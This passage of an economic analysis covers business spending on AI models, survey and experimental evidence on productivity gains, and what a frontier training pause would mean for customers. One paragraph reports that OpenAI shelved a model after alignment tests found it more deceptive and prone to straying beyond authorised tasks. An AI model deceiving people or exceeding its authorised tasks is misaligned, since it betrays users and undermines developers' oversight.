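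Opus, Fable and Sol have a smaller share of tokens than of spending, because each of their tokens costs more. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, published in September, put their share of tokens at 45 percent, down from a peak of 53 percent in August. Most of the growth in volume was coming from cheaper models such as Sonnet. Companies therefore use cheaper models for most of their tokens but spend most of their money on strong ones, and a developer's revenue depends on how much they spend.

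Anthropic has since lowered its prices. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. Ramp's November figures only run to October, so they cannot show the effect of the cut.

Kharazian told Hammond that data-retention rules imposed by the Trump administration had also held Fable 5 back. A law firm that has promised its clients confidentiality may be unable to use a model if the developer keeps a copy of every request. According to *Fable 5.2 billiger, Claude Data kommt ungefragt* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic still requires 30 days of retention for Fable 5.2 unless it expressly agrees otherwise. If Fable's share now rises, looser retention rules cannot be the reason, but it will be hard to separate the effect of the lower price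 from that of the better model.

### Whom the records leave out

In September, 55.9 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of businesses, found in the spring that only 19.8 percent had used AI in the previous two weeks. Benaich (2026) warns in *AI adoption in 2026* that such figures measure different things, because a company can pay for a tool that its staff rarely open, or use a free one. But part of the gap comes from the sample, because Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) describes them as more "tech-forward" than most.

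The records also miss a lot of AI use. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, points out that Ramp's index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. If a clinic's records system drafts letters with a small model, the clinic pays its software supplier and no AI company appears on the bill. The records also leave out purchases made outside Ramp and companies in other countries. Most of these gaps probably hide cheaper models, because suppliers of free tools and office software have good reason to keep costs down.

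Spending is also uneven. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, and that most of these are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. In October the median company in the top 1 percent spent $10,200 per employee per month on AI. The median company overall spent $16.32, less than the price of a typical chatbot subscription. Most organisations therefore make little use of frontier models, but the few that pay for most of the industry's computing power buy models at or near the frontier.

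### How companies keep the bill down

One way to save money is **task routing**, which means sending each job to the cheapest model that can do it well enough. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 letters a day. Software called a router chooses a model for each letter, either by fixed rules or by using a small model to estimate its difficulty. A small model answers a request for a copy of a policy, and the strongest model handles a disputed claim. If an answer fails a check, the router tries again with a stronger model. Suppose the strongest model costs 20 cents a letter and the small one half a cent. Using the strongest for everything would cost $200 a day, but if the small model can handle 900 of the letters, the bill falls to $24.50.

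Price differences this large do exist. In *Model release exhaustion*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, who like Selland used data from OpenRouter, found that six models accounted for 80 percent of its traffic in one week of August. These models cost on average one-fortieth as much as Fable 5 and scored about 77 percent as well as the best models on tests of ability.

A low price per token does not always make a job cheap. A weak model may make mistakes, use many more tokens and still leave a person to fix the result. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimated that Opus 4.8 could complete a typical business task for an agent to a fixed standard of quality for about $2.56. He judged it the best model for the money, although its price per token was among the highest. This would explain why routing has not moved most spending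 to the cheapest models. Routing saves a lot on simple letters but much less on long programming jobs, and engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

That may change as other departments use AI more. Customer support made up 13.3 percent of this spending in October, up from 0.8 percent in June, and Kharazian expects it to rely on faster, cheaper models. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) also mentions models built for specific business tasks, which use fewer tokens.

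Some companies have also told Ramp that they make a standard model the default for all staff, so employees get a frontier model only if they choose it. This looked like part of a wider cutback in August, when monthly spending per employee among the top 1 percent of AI spenders fell from about $8,000 to $7,200. In early November, SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) still treated July as the peak, but a week later Ramp reported the October figure of $10,200. One month's fall is weak evidence that companies have reached a limit, because Ramp revises its estimates for this small group and many engineers take holidays in August.

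Companies can also choose open-weight models. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that these models account for 19 percent of business use, up from 11 percent a year earlier, but only 4 percent of spending. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models, though Ramp's figures also suggest that open-weight models play a small role. In August, only 6.4 percent of the businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering open-weight models. Those platforms also sell closed models, so the share paying for open-weight models is probably smaller. But Ramp's data would not include companies that run downloaded models on their own computers.

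First-time buyers still mostly choose American AI companies. It is mainly experienced customers, who also spend the most, that are turning to open-weight models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that cheaper models appealed to these customers for particular tasks but had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

These models are close behind the frontier. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the benchmark scores of the best closed models on sale about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap also depends on the task. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

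### When a pause would reach customers

The main objection to Clements is that the popular cheaper models are themselves new. In the July table, about 95 percent of the listed spending went to models released in February 2026 or later, which were no more than six months old. The three models numbered 4.5 took the rest. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the investor a16z from when the 4.5 models were recent, found a similar preference. In it, 75 percent of Anthropic's customers regularly used Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, far more than used its older, cheaper models. OpenAI's customers were slower to stop using earlier models.

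Opus 5 is an example of a cheaper model that is also newer. Anthropic released it on 24 July, about seven weeks after Fable 5. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reported that it came close to Fable 5 at half the price. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as better than Fable 5 at many tasks, with knowledge up to May 2026. Within about a month, businesses were spending more on it than on Fable 5. Customers who chose it over the most expensive model were still buying a product of the same research.

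If governments had banned training above the frontier at the start of June, Anthropic might still have been able to finish Opus 5, depending on how the law measured capability. If the ban had also covered research into cheaper models, Opus 5 might never have appeared.

How soon a pause affects a customer depends on how long developers take to release any finished models and how far behind the newest models the customer buys. Suppose a worldwide ban on training above the frontier begins on 1 January 2027, and assume developers take two months to release their finished models. The other delays come from Opus 5, Raschka's estimate, and a company that waits six months before it adopts anything.

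| What the company buys | Delay behind the newest model | Last improvement arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The newest models | None | 1 March |
| Cheaper models of nearly the same ability | About two months | 1 May |
| The best open-weight models | About three months | 1 June |
| Any new model, after a six-month wait | Six months | 1 September |

If the ban also covered cheaper models, the second and third dates would move back to 1 March, since developers could release only what they had already finished. A company would notice the pause a few months after its date in the table, when the upgrade it had expected did not come.

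A six-month pause would therefore end before the slowest of these customers had run out of better models to move to. In a pause of one or two years, the extra time Amodei hopes to gain, all four would spend some months with no better model available.

### Two interruptions in 2026

Customers have twice gone without a frontier model they would otherwise have had. The first was Fable 5. According to Hammond, Anthropic launched it in early June, and the Trump administration forced the company to withdraw it on national-security grounds, then allowed it back on 1 July. Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the withdrawal, and then recovered.

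There is some evidence that new frontier models affect sales, even though few customers choose them. Between May and July, Anthropic's annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose by $18 billion to $65 billion. If Fable 5 had the same 11 percent share among all Anthropic's customers as among Ramp's, it brought in about $7 billion of the July figure. It could then account directly for at most two-fifths of the growth, and for less if some of its buyers would otherwise have paid for Opus. This calculation leaves out any customers who were attracted by the new model but then chose a cheaper one.

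The withdrawal differed from a general pause. It lasted less than a month, and customers may have postponed projects because they expected Fable 5 to return. Some may also have worried that the government would restrict other Anthropic models. Customers who wanted something better could look at Anthropic's rivals, whereas a general pause would stop every company from offering a more capable model.

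The second interruption affected a model that customers had never used. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

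OpenAI's business suffered no obvious damage in October. Kharazian found that businesses spent 2.1 percent more on OpenAI's tokens than in September, compared with 0.5 percent more on Anthropic's. The share of businesses paying OpenAI stayed at 40.6 percent, while Anthropic's rose by 1.1 percentage points to 44.8 percent. OpenAI might have done better if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody knows what the model would have cost or how many customers would have switched to it. Prices were also falling quickly, so spending grew much more slowly than use. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, a very recent model, so they waited at most a few weeks longer for the next one.

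## How quickly existing models produce value in firms

Customers have more reason to keep buying AI through a pause if the models they already have are making them money. Far more firms use AI than can find a gain from it in their accounts. Suppose a wholesaler of building supplies gives its 200 staff access to a chatbot. A few months later, perhaps 60 of them use it every week, mostly to write e-mails and look up product details. A year after that, the firm might redesign the work by letting an agent take orders and moving the clerks who used to type them in to dealing with late deliveries. It has a measurable gain only when it handles more orders for the same total spending, including what it pays for the AI.

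### From access to gain

The newest evidence on these four stages comes from four surveys. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any part of their work, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers the answers from December 2025 to early May. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page updated through the year, draws on a random sample of American employees. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people around the world. The Bank of England asks British firms how much AI has changed their productivity, and *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) quotes the result that the Bank published in November.

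| Stage | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 17 to 20 percent of US firms use AI | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Access | 49 percent of US employees say their employer has integrated AI (August 2026) | Gallup |
| Regular use | 32 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a week, and 16 percent use it daily (August 2026) | Gallup |
| Redesigned work | 14 percent of employees whose employer has integrated AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done (May 2026) | Gallup |
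| Redesigned work | About 28 percent say their organisation has fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Measurable gain | 37 percent credit AI with some positive effect on their organisation's earnings | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Measurable gain | UK firms estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5 percent in three years | Heaton |

Access and regular use are growing quickly. TechInformed reported that the Census figure passed 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) put it at a quarter in December. Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises* that 10 percent of employees used AI daily in August 2025, so daily use grew by more than half in a year. The share is 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance, 24 percent in professional services and 8 to 17 percent in all other industries.

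Redesign is much rarer. Gallup's 14 percent covers only employees whose organisation has integrated AI. They are about half of American employees, so the figure is equivalent to about 7 percent of the whole workforce. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) found that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. These employees are doing the same jobs but doing some tasks faster. McKinsey's figure for redesign is higher. It includes nearly three-quarters of the 92 respondents whom McKinsey calls high performers and a quarter of the other 1,429.

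Gains are even harder to find. Eighty percent of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent reported any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. That second figure was about the same in 2025, even though the share of organisations using AI on a large scale has since risen from 38 to 44 percent and the best models have improved a great deal. If the main obstacle had been the lack of a better model, more firms should have reported a gain by 2026. However, the question would miss larger gains at firms that had already reported an effect in 2025. McKinsey's count of high performers partly corrects for this, since they must attribute at least 5 percent of earnings to AI, but it also stayed flat, at about 6 percent.

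The British estimate is also small. The Bank of England calculates that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker since early 2024. Heaton gives the example of a team that handled 200 jobs a month three years ago and now handles 201 because of AI. According to the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), output per worker has lately grown by about 1.5 percent a year. AI therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of that growth. The Bank attributes much of the recent growth to firms that kept more staff than they needed when workers were scarce in 2022 and 2023, and have hired fewer since. Productivity has picked up in shops, hotels and restaurants as well as in information and communication, where AI should matter most.

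According to MNI's *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*, firms that the Bank surveyed expected AI to add 0.6 percent a year to their productivity over three years, at least three times the recent rate. Jonathan Haskel, who used to help set the Bank's interest rates, said this "is really a lot". Firms have overestimated how quickly AI would have effects before. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14 percent reported in 2026 that it had.

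### Why the surveys disagree

About a fifth of American firms use AI, while nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents say their organisations do. Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size, and large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 percent of workers.

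Estimates of AI adoption also depend on whether a survey asks firms or individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent adoption rate among firms with a survey in which 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. An accountant may use a free chatbot without telling her employer, who then truthfully says that the firm has not adopted AI. Conversely, a company of 1,000 people may count as an adopter because six of them have a subscription.

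Differences in wording and time period also make the surveys hard to compare. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" and began asking about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A builder who used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no in October and yes in December. Gallup's broadest figure, 53 percent, includes anyone who uses AI at work a few times a year, and many of them would not have used it in a given two-week period. Some disagreements may only reflect different dates. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in October that 28 percent of employees used AI at least weekly, based on a two-year study that Gallup helped to carry out. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) reported that Gallup's own figure for use a few times a week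 was 28 percent in February.

McKinsey's respondents are the least typical of those in these surveys. Among those who described their own use of AI, more than 70 percent were executives or senior managers, and over a third of the whole sample worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion a year. Their answers about earnings are opinions that McKinsey did not check against company accounts. McKinsey also sells advice on redesigning work, so it has a commercial interest in its finding that the most successful firms redesign their work, though the finding may well be right. It is safest to compare each survey with its own earlier results, and these comparisons show fast growth in the use of AI but not in reported gains.

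### Studies that measure the work

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring what people do. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, giving a randomly chosen group an AI tool built into the software they already used for e-mail, meetings and documents. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on e-mail. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of tasks that people did. This may be partly because the experiment gave the tool to individual workers, who cannot change how a whole department holds its meetings on their own.

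In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average. The study found no change in their pay or hours and ruled out an average effect of more than about 2 percent. Pay is an imperfect measure of value because an employer can keep the whole gain, but a large and widespread gain should probably have affected hours.

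Results are better where the work is narrow and the software builds AI directly into it. Brookings (2026) cites a study in which customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, with new staff gaining most. The company introduced the assistant to different people at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 family, which is older than ChatGPT. A firm with suitable work could therefore have gained a lot from a model that is weak by current standards.

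The best-known contrary result comes from a METR trial in early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks and took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains*, 2026). METR's later data suggested that AI might now speed up such work, but the way programmers and tasks entered the sample prevented a reliable estimate. The tools of early 2025 are also far behind today's, so the trial is better evidence about people learning an awkward new tool than about what programmers can do now.

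People can save time on a task within months without their firm producing more. They might spend two hours saved on e-mail writing more e-mail, doing better work or going home earlier. The Brookings briefing also describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI, and about 90 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. If 90 percent of the British firms in the Bank's survey also saw no effect, an average gain of 0.5 percent across all of them would mean a gain of about 5 percent at the remaining tenth.

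### What developers' revenue can show

AI developers' revenue suggests much faster uptake. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by 38 percent between May and July 2026. Firms are unlikely to spend so much more on something useless, especially since many pay by the token and can stop at any time.

But a small number of buyers can produce this growth. Kharazian found in Ramp's data that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. If those customers double their spending while other businesses change nothing, this revenue rises by 80 percent and the typical firm is no more productive. Much of these customers' spending is on programming, where a computer can often test whether the output works.

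The sums are also small beside the world economy, which produces roughly $120 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue in July, $65 billion, was about 0.05 percent of that. Even if every dollar spent on its models brought the customer three dollars of extra output, the gain would be about 0.16 percent of world output, which could easily fail to show up in national statistics. Revenue can therefore grow rapidly while measured productivity grows very little.

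AI developers' revenue measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than the value they get. A company might pay for an expensive trial and abandon it with nothing gained, while a clinic might save an hour a day using a free chatbot. Some of this revenue is also money that would otherwise have gone to software companies. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Those organisations presumably save something by doing so.

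The Bank of England estimates that new AI-related activity accounts for just under a fifth of Britain's economic growth since the start of 2026. It says this appears to come from developing and installing AI rather than from gains in the firms that adopt it. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), a post on the Bank staff's blog, Bank Underground, compares this with the spread of computers in the United States. Companies that made computers and software contributed strongly to productivity growth at first, and industries that used them heavily contributed later. AI may follow the same course, but rising AI sales alone are not enough evidence that it will. They do show that the largest customers found enough value in existing models to buy more of them, and those customers matter most to demand for computing power.

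### Costs first, gains later

The productivity J-curve, which Spence uses in his forecast, is one explanation for weak results. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the idea, which is partly about measurement. Suppose the wholesaler's 200 staff handle 2,000 orders a week. For a year, 20 of them stop handling orders to clean up customer records and write procedures for the new agent. The firm now handles 1,800 orders a week, and its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. Yet those 20 people have been developing a better way of working, which is valuable but which statisticians mostly do not count as output. The next year all 200 handle orders again and manage 2,200 a week. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent, which overstates the improvement because the previous year's figure was too low.

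*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for this pattern, using Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI in production became less productive and less profitable in the short run, and the declines were largest at older firms. Firms that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster, if they survived. The AI was mostly of an earlier kind, such as software that inspects parts or predicts when a machine will fail. A chatbot is cheaper to install, so the short-run decline may be smaller, but rebuilding a department around AI agents seems more similar to what these manufacturers did.

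Early figures are disappointing both for a technology that follows the J-curve and for one that will never pay off, so they are not evidence for either. It would help to know whether firms are investing in new ways of working. McKinsey's figures suggest that about a quarter are and most are not, in which case many firms have yet to begin the investment that the J-curve describes.

American factories took decades to switch to electric motors. Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that motors supplied less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power in 1899, and only a little over half by about 1920. The big rise in productivity came in the 1920s. Many owners had sound multi-storey buildings laid out for steam, and it did not pay to tear them down early. An AI adopter usually has no building to replace, but may have a 20-year-old computer system that still works and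 nobody wants to change.

### Which delays a better model could shorten

A pause would matter more for some of these delays, such as those caused by AI mistakes, than for others. If the wholesaler's agent gets one order in 20 wrong, somebody has to check all 20, and the firm saves little. One survey that Brookings mentions found that workers spent as much time fixing poor AI output as they saved by using it. If the agent got only one order in 2,000 wrong, the firm could check just a small sample. Better software around the model can also catch some errors, so errors would still fall during a pause, but more slowly.

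Stronger models can also help install AI. An agent that writes good code can connect an old stock system to a new ordering system in days, whereas the wholesaler might have waited months for a contractor. Running costs also slow adoption, and research tends to lower them. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that these costs had limited their use of AI, and those firms would benefit from cheaper models of the same quality. A ban that also covered research into cheaper models would hurt those firms most.

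Other delays depend on people rather than on the model. The wholesaler may need a large customer to agree that an agent can accept its orders, and an insurer to say who pays if the agent sends the wrong steel to a building site. A hospital needs its regulator's approval. Support from managers also matters. Gallup found that employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were 8.7 times as likely to say that it had transformed their organisation's work, though some of that gap must arise because managers are keener on AI where it already works well. Many small American firms tell the Census Bureau that AI is "not applicable" to their business. They may be right, or nobody may have shown them a use for it, and releasing a new model will not be enough to find out which.

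Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey says that the constraint on firms is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". This fits the view of AI as a normal technology, which implies that a short pause would hardly affect adoption. The counterargument is that a sufficiently capable agent needs less reorganisation around it, just as a competent new employee can start work without the firm redrawing its procedures. If so, later models would make it unnecessary for firms to rearrange their work as they are struggling to do for today's models. That possibility also gives firms a reason to wait.

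### Waiting for the next model

Firms have long hesitated for this reason. Charles Babbage described in 1832 how machines for making net had improved so fast that their makers abandoned some unfinished because newer designs had already made them obsolete. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On Technological Expectations* (1976) that a firm may be right to postpone buying a machine that would pay for itself today if it expects a much better one soon. Managers who seem slow or timid may simply be forecasting well. By this reasoning, faster improvement can delay adoption, so a pause could speed it up.

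*Technological Expectations and Adoption of Improved Technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) models this mathematically. In the model, a firm doesn't know when the next advance will come or how large it will be. It upgrades once the gap between its own technology and the best available passes a threshold. If it expects faster progress, the threshold rises and it waits longer. If time passes with no advance, the firm may come to expect slower progress and buy a technology it had earlier turned down. A frontier pause would put many firms in this situation at once.

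Suppose the wholesaler can reorganise its ordering around today's model for $3 million and save $2 million a year. A better model would save $3 million a year, but the firm would have to spend another $3 million to reorganise again. The table shows how the firm's total gain over five years, in millions of dollars and ignoring interest, depends on when the better model arrives.

| | Better model in one year | Better model in two years | No better model in five years |
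|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganise now and keep today's model | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reorganise now and again for the better model | 8 | 7 | – |
| Wait for the better model | 9 | 6 | 0 |

With a better model a year away, the wholesaler should wait. A pause that delayed the model to the second year would lead the wholesaler to start now, but its best possible outcome would fall from $9 million to $7 million. Faster adoption during a pause would therefore not prove that firms had benefited from the pause.

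The firm should start now if it would save more before the better model arrives than it would spend on reorganising again. The wholesaler would save $2 million a year and have to repeat $3 million of work, so waiting makes sense only if the better model is less than 18 months away. If the new model fitted into the same procedures and the change cost only $500,000, the wholesaler would gain $10.5 million by starting now and upgrading after a year, against $9 million by waiting. Switching models is often that easy, because a program can send its requests to a new one with few alterations. Firms therefore have little reason to delay buying a subscription, but more reason to delay rebuilding a department, because they might have to do that work again.

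Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also conclude that faster improvement can call for slower adoption, but their argument is about danger. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster and may turn out to be harmful. If disaster strikes, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more powerful the technology has become. They ask what a planner would do who counted all the damage, including the part that falls on people outside the firm. In the simplest version, the planner adopts the technology only in sectors where the possible damage is below a threshold *L*:

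*L* = *α* + (*ρ* − *g*) × *K*

*α* is the benefit of using the new technology, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *g* is the rate at which the new technology improves. *K* is everything else, such as how far ahead the technology already is and how likely a disaster seems. If people discount the future at 5 percent a year and the technology improves by 3 percent, the bracket is 2 percent. If it improves by 4 percent, the bracket is 1 percent, so the margin by which the damage may exceed the benefit is half as large, and the planner adopts the technology in fewer sectors. Faster improvement also widens the lead over the old technology, which favours adoption, but Acemoglu and Lensman show that the wider lead can outweigh the need for caution only for a while.

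Firms in this model never wait for a better version, because they get each improvement automatically once they have adopted the technology. Without government intervention, they may adopt too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. So the result gives governments a reason to allow AI into schools or hospitals sooner when its power is growing slowly, but it does not predict that a pause would make firms adopt faster. The model also assumes that people worry less the longer they go without a disaster, and a pause would give them more time without one before the technology became more dangerous.

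Evidence that firms are now waiting to adopt AI is hard to find. An indirect test is to compare firms' plans with what they did, because firms that keep postponing should fall short of their plans. In the third quarter of 2023, TechInformed reports, American businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. By the end of 2025, when models were improving faster, just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months and just over 21 percent did. The shortfall had disappeared, whereas growing hesitation would have widened it. The test is weak because a firm that has decided to wait may not report any plan.

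Purchases also suggest that firms are not waiting for better models. Businesses on Ramp's platform spent most of their Anthropic budget on models less than six months old, although they knew that newer ones would soon follow, and 60 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected to invest more in AI over the next year. Waiting is more plausible where changes are expensive to repeat. Between McKinsey's last two surveys, the share of organisations using agents on a large scale stayed at 22 percent among smaller ones but rose from 27 to 40 percent among large ones. Some of the smaller organisations may be waiting for agents that need less setup. They may just as well lack the staff or the money, and a pause would not solve either problem.

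A pause with a known end date could also encourage firms to wait as the end approaches. With the wholesaler's original figures, a firm that expects a better model soon after a two-year pause should either start in the first few months or wait until the pause ends. If the pause lasted one year and a better model were due straight afterwards, the firm should wait from the beginning.

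## What each year of better models adds

During a pause, firms would go without the improvements that new models would have brought. That loss seems small by one measure and very large by another. In one experiment, professionals who worked with AI finished their tasks about 8 percent faster for each year of progress in the models. But the share of freelance projects that AI could complete acceptably on its own rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in the 13 months to November 2026.

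### Work done with AI's help

The 8 percent comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), by Ali Merali of Yale University. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid research. Participants had to earn over $40,000 a year and have at least a year's experience, and the screening eliminated about 90 percent of applicants. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 models or no AI. The models ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023, to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

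The nine tasks took an average of about 26 minutes each. In one, managers chose between three steel suppliers for a new transit hub, and in another, analysts used a trial with shoppers to judge whether a website should change its checkout page. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. Participants received $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if it was graded 5 or higher.

Access to any of the models raised the average grade by 0.6 points. Merali also reports that it raised basic earnings per minute by 81 percent, but this seems too high because it compares the gain with an estimate for one particular kind of task. The simple averages in the appendix, 98 cents a minute without AI and $1.47 with it, give a gain of 50 percent. The average time fell by only 6 percent, which could be chance, so much of the 50 percent gain comes from people who finished very quickly.

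Merali compared task times with the release dates of the models people used. People took about 8 percent less time for each year newer their model was, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 15 percent. At 8 percent, a 25-minute task would take 23 minutes with a model one year newer and about 21 minutes with a model two years newer.

Merali then estimated how much of this came from larger training runs. People who had AI took about 6 percent less time when the model had ten times as much training compute. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, so it would account for 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points that this calculation gives for the yearly gain. Merali credits the other 3.5 points to better algorithms, though they would also include people getting better at using AI. The paper gives the split as 56 to 44 percent in one place and 58 to 42 in another.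 If either split is right, a law that limited only training compute would leave almost half of the yearly gain untouched. But the estimate for training compute is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

A more serious problem is that Merali treated people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, so some of the benefit of having any AI counts as a benefit of having newer AI. For example, grades for analytical tasks rose by almost 0.4 points for each year of progress when the people without AI were included, but did not rise with training compute among those who had AI.

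Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks alone, graded to the same standards. Ten times the training compute raised a model's grade by half a point, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had, so they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. They could have earned the bonus by handing in a strong model's draft unchanged. Perhaps they did not recognise how good it was, but the experiment cannot show why they changed it. In a pause, users like these would miss out on some time savings but no gains in quality.

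In an earlier experiment, also published as *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, using one of 13 models or none. Across 1,800 tasks, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time taken by 12.3 percent and raised the grade by a quarter of a point. If training compute grows sixfold a year, added compute alone would cut the time by about 10 percent a year, twice what Merali later found for consultants, analysts and managers. Slower translators saved 21.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for faster ones.

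Both experiments used models that are now old and tested them in a way that is now outdated. Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2026), a summary of the work, notes that participants could only exchange text with a chatbot, which could not run code or use other tools, and that half-hour tasks may not resemble projects that last several days. The results also leave out programming, where businesses spend the most on AI. Merali's 2025 registration, apparently for the same trial, lists plans to include software engineers and solicitors and to compare 16 models.

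A year of progress may also bring more now than it did then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concluded that progress had sped up. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. All of Merali's models came out before the end of that slower period. If time savings had doubled too, they would now be about 15 percent a year. They may have risen by less, because Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

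### Work done without help

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole jobs that freelancers have done for pay. According to ifeng's *AI Work Rankings* (2026, in Chinese), the index has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the projects were worth about $600 on average. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the percentage of projects that pass.

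| Result published | Best agent or model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 |
| First half of 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 16.1 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21 percent for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cheaper or slightly older models therefore do about half as well on these projects as the best one. That gap is much larger than the one most chatbot users would notice.

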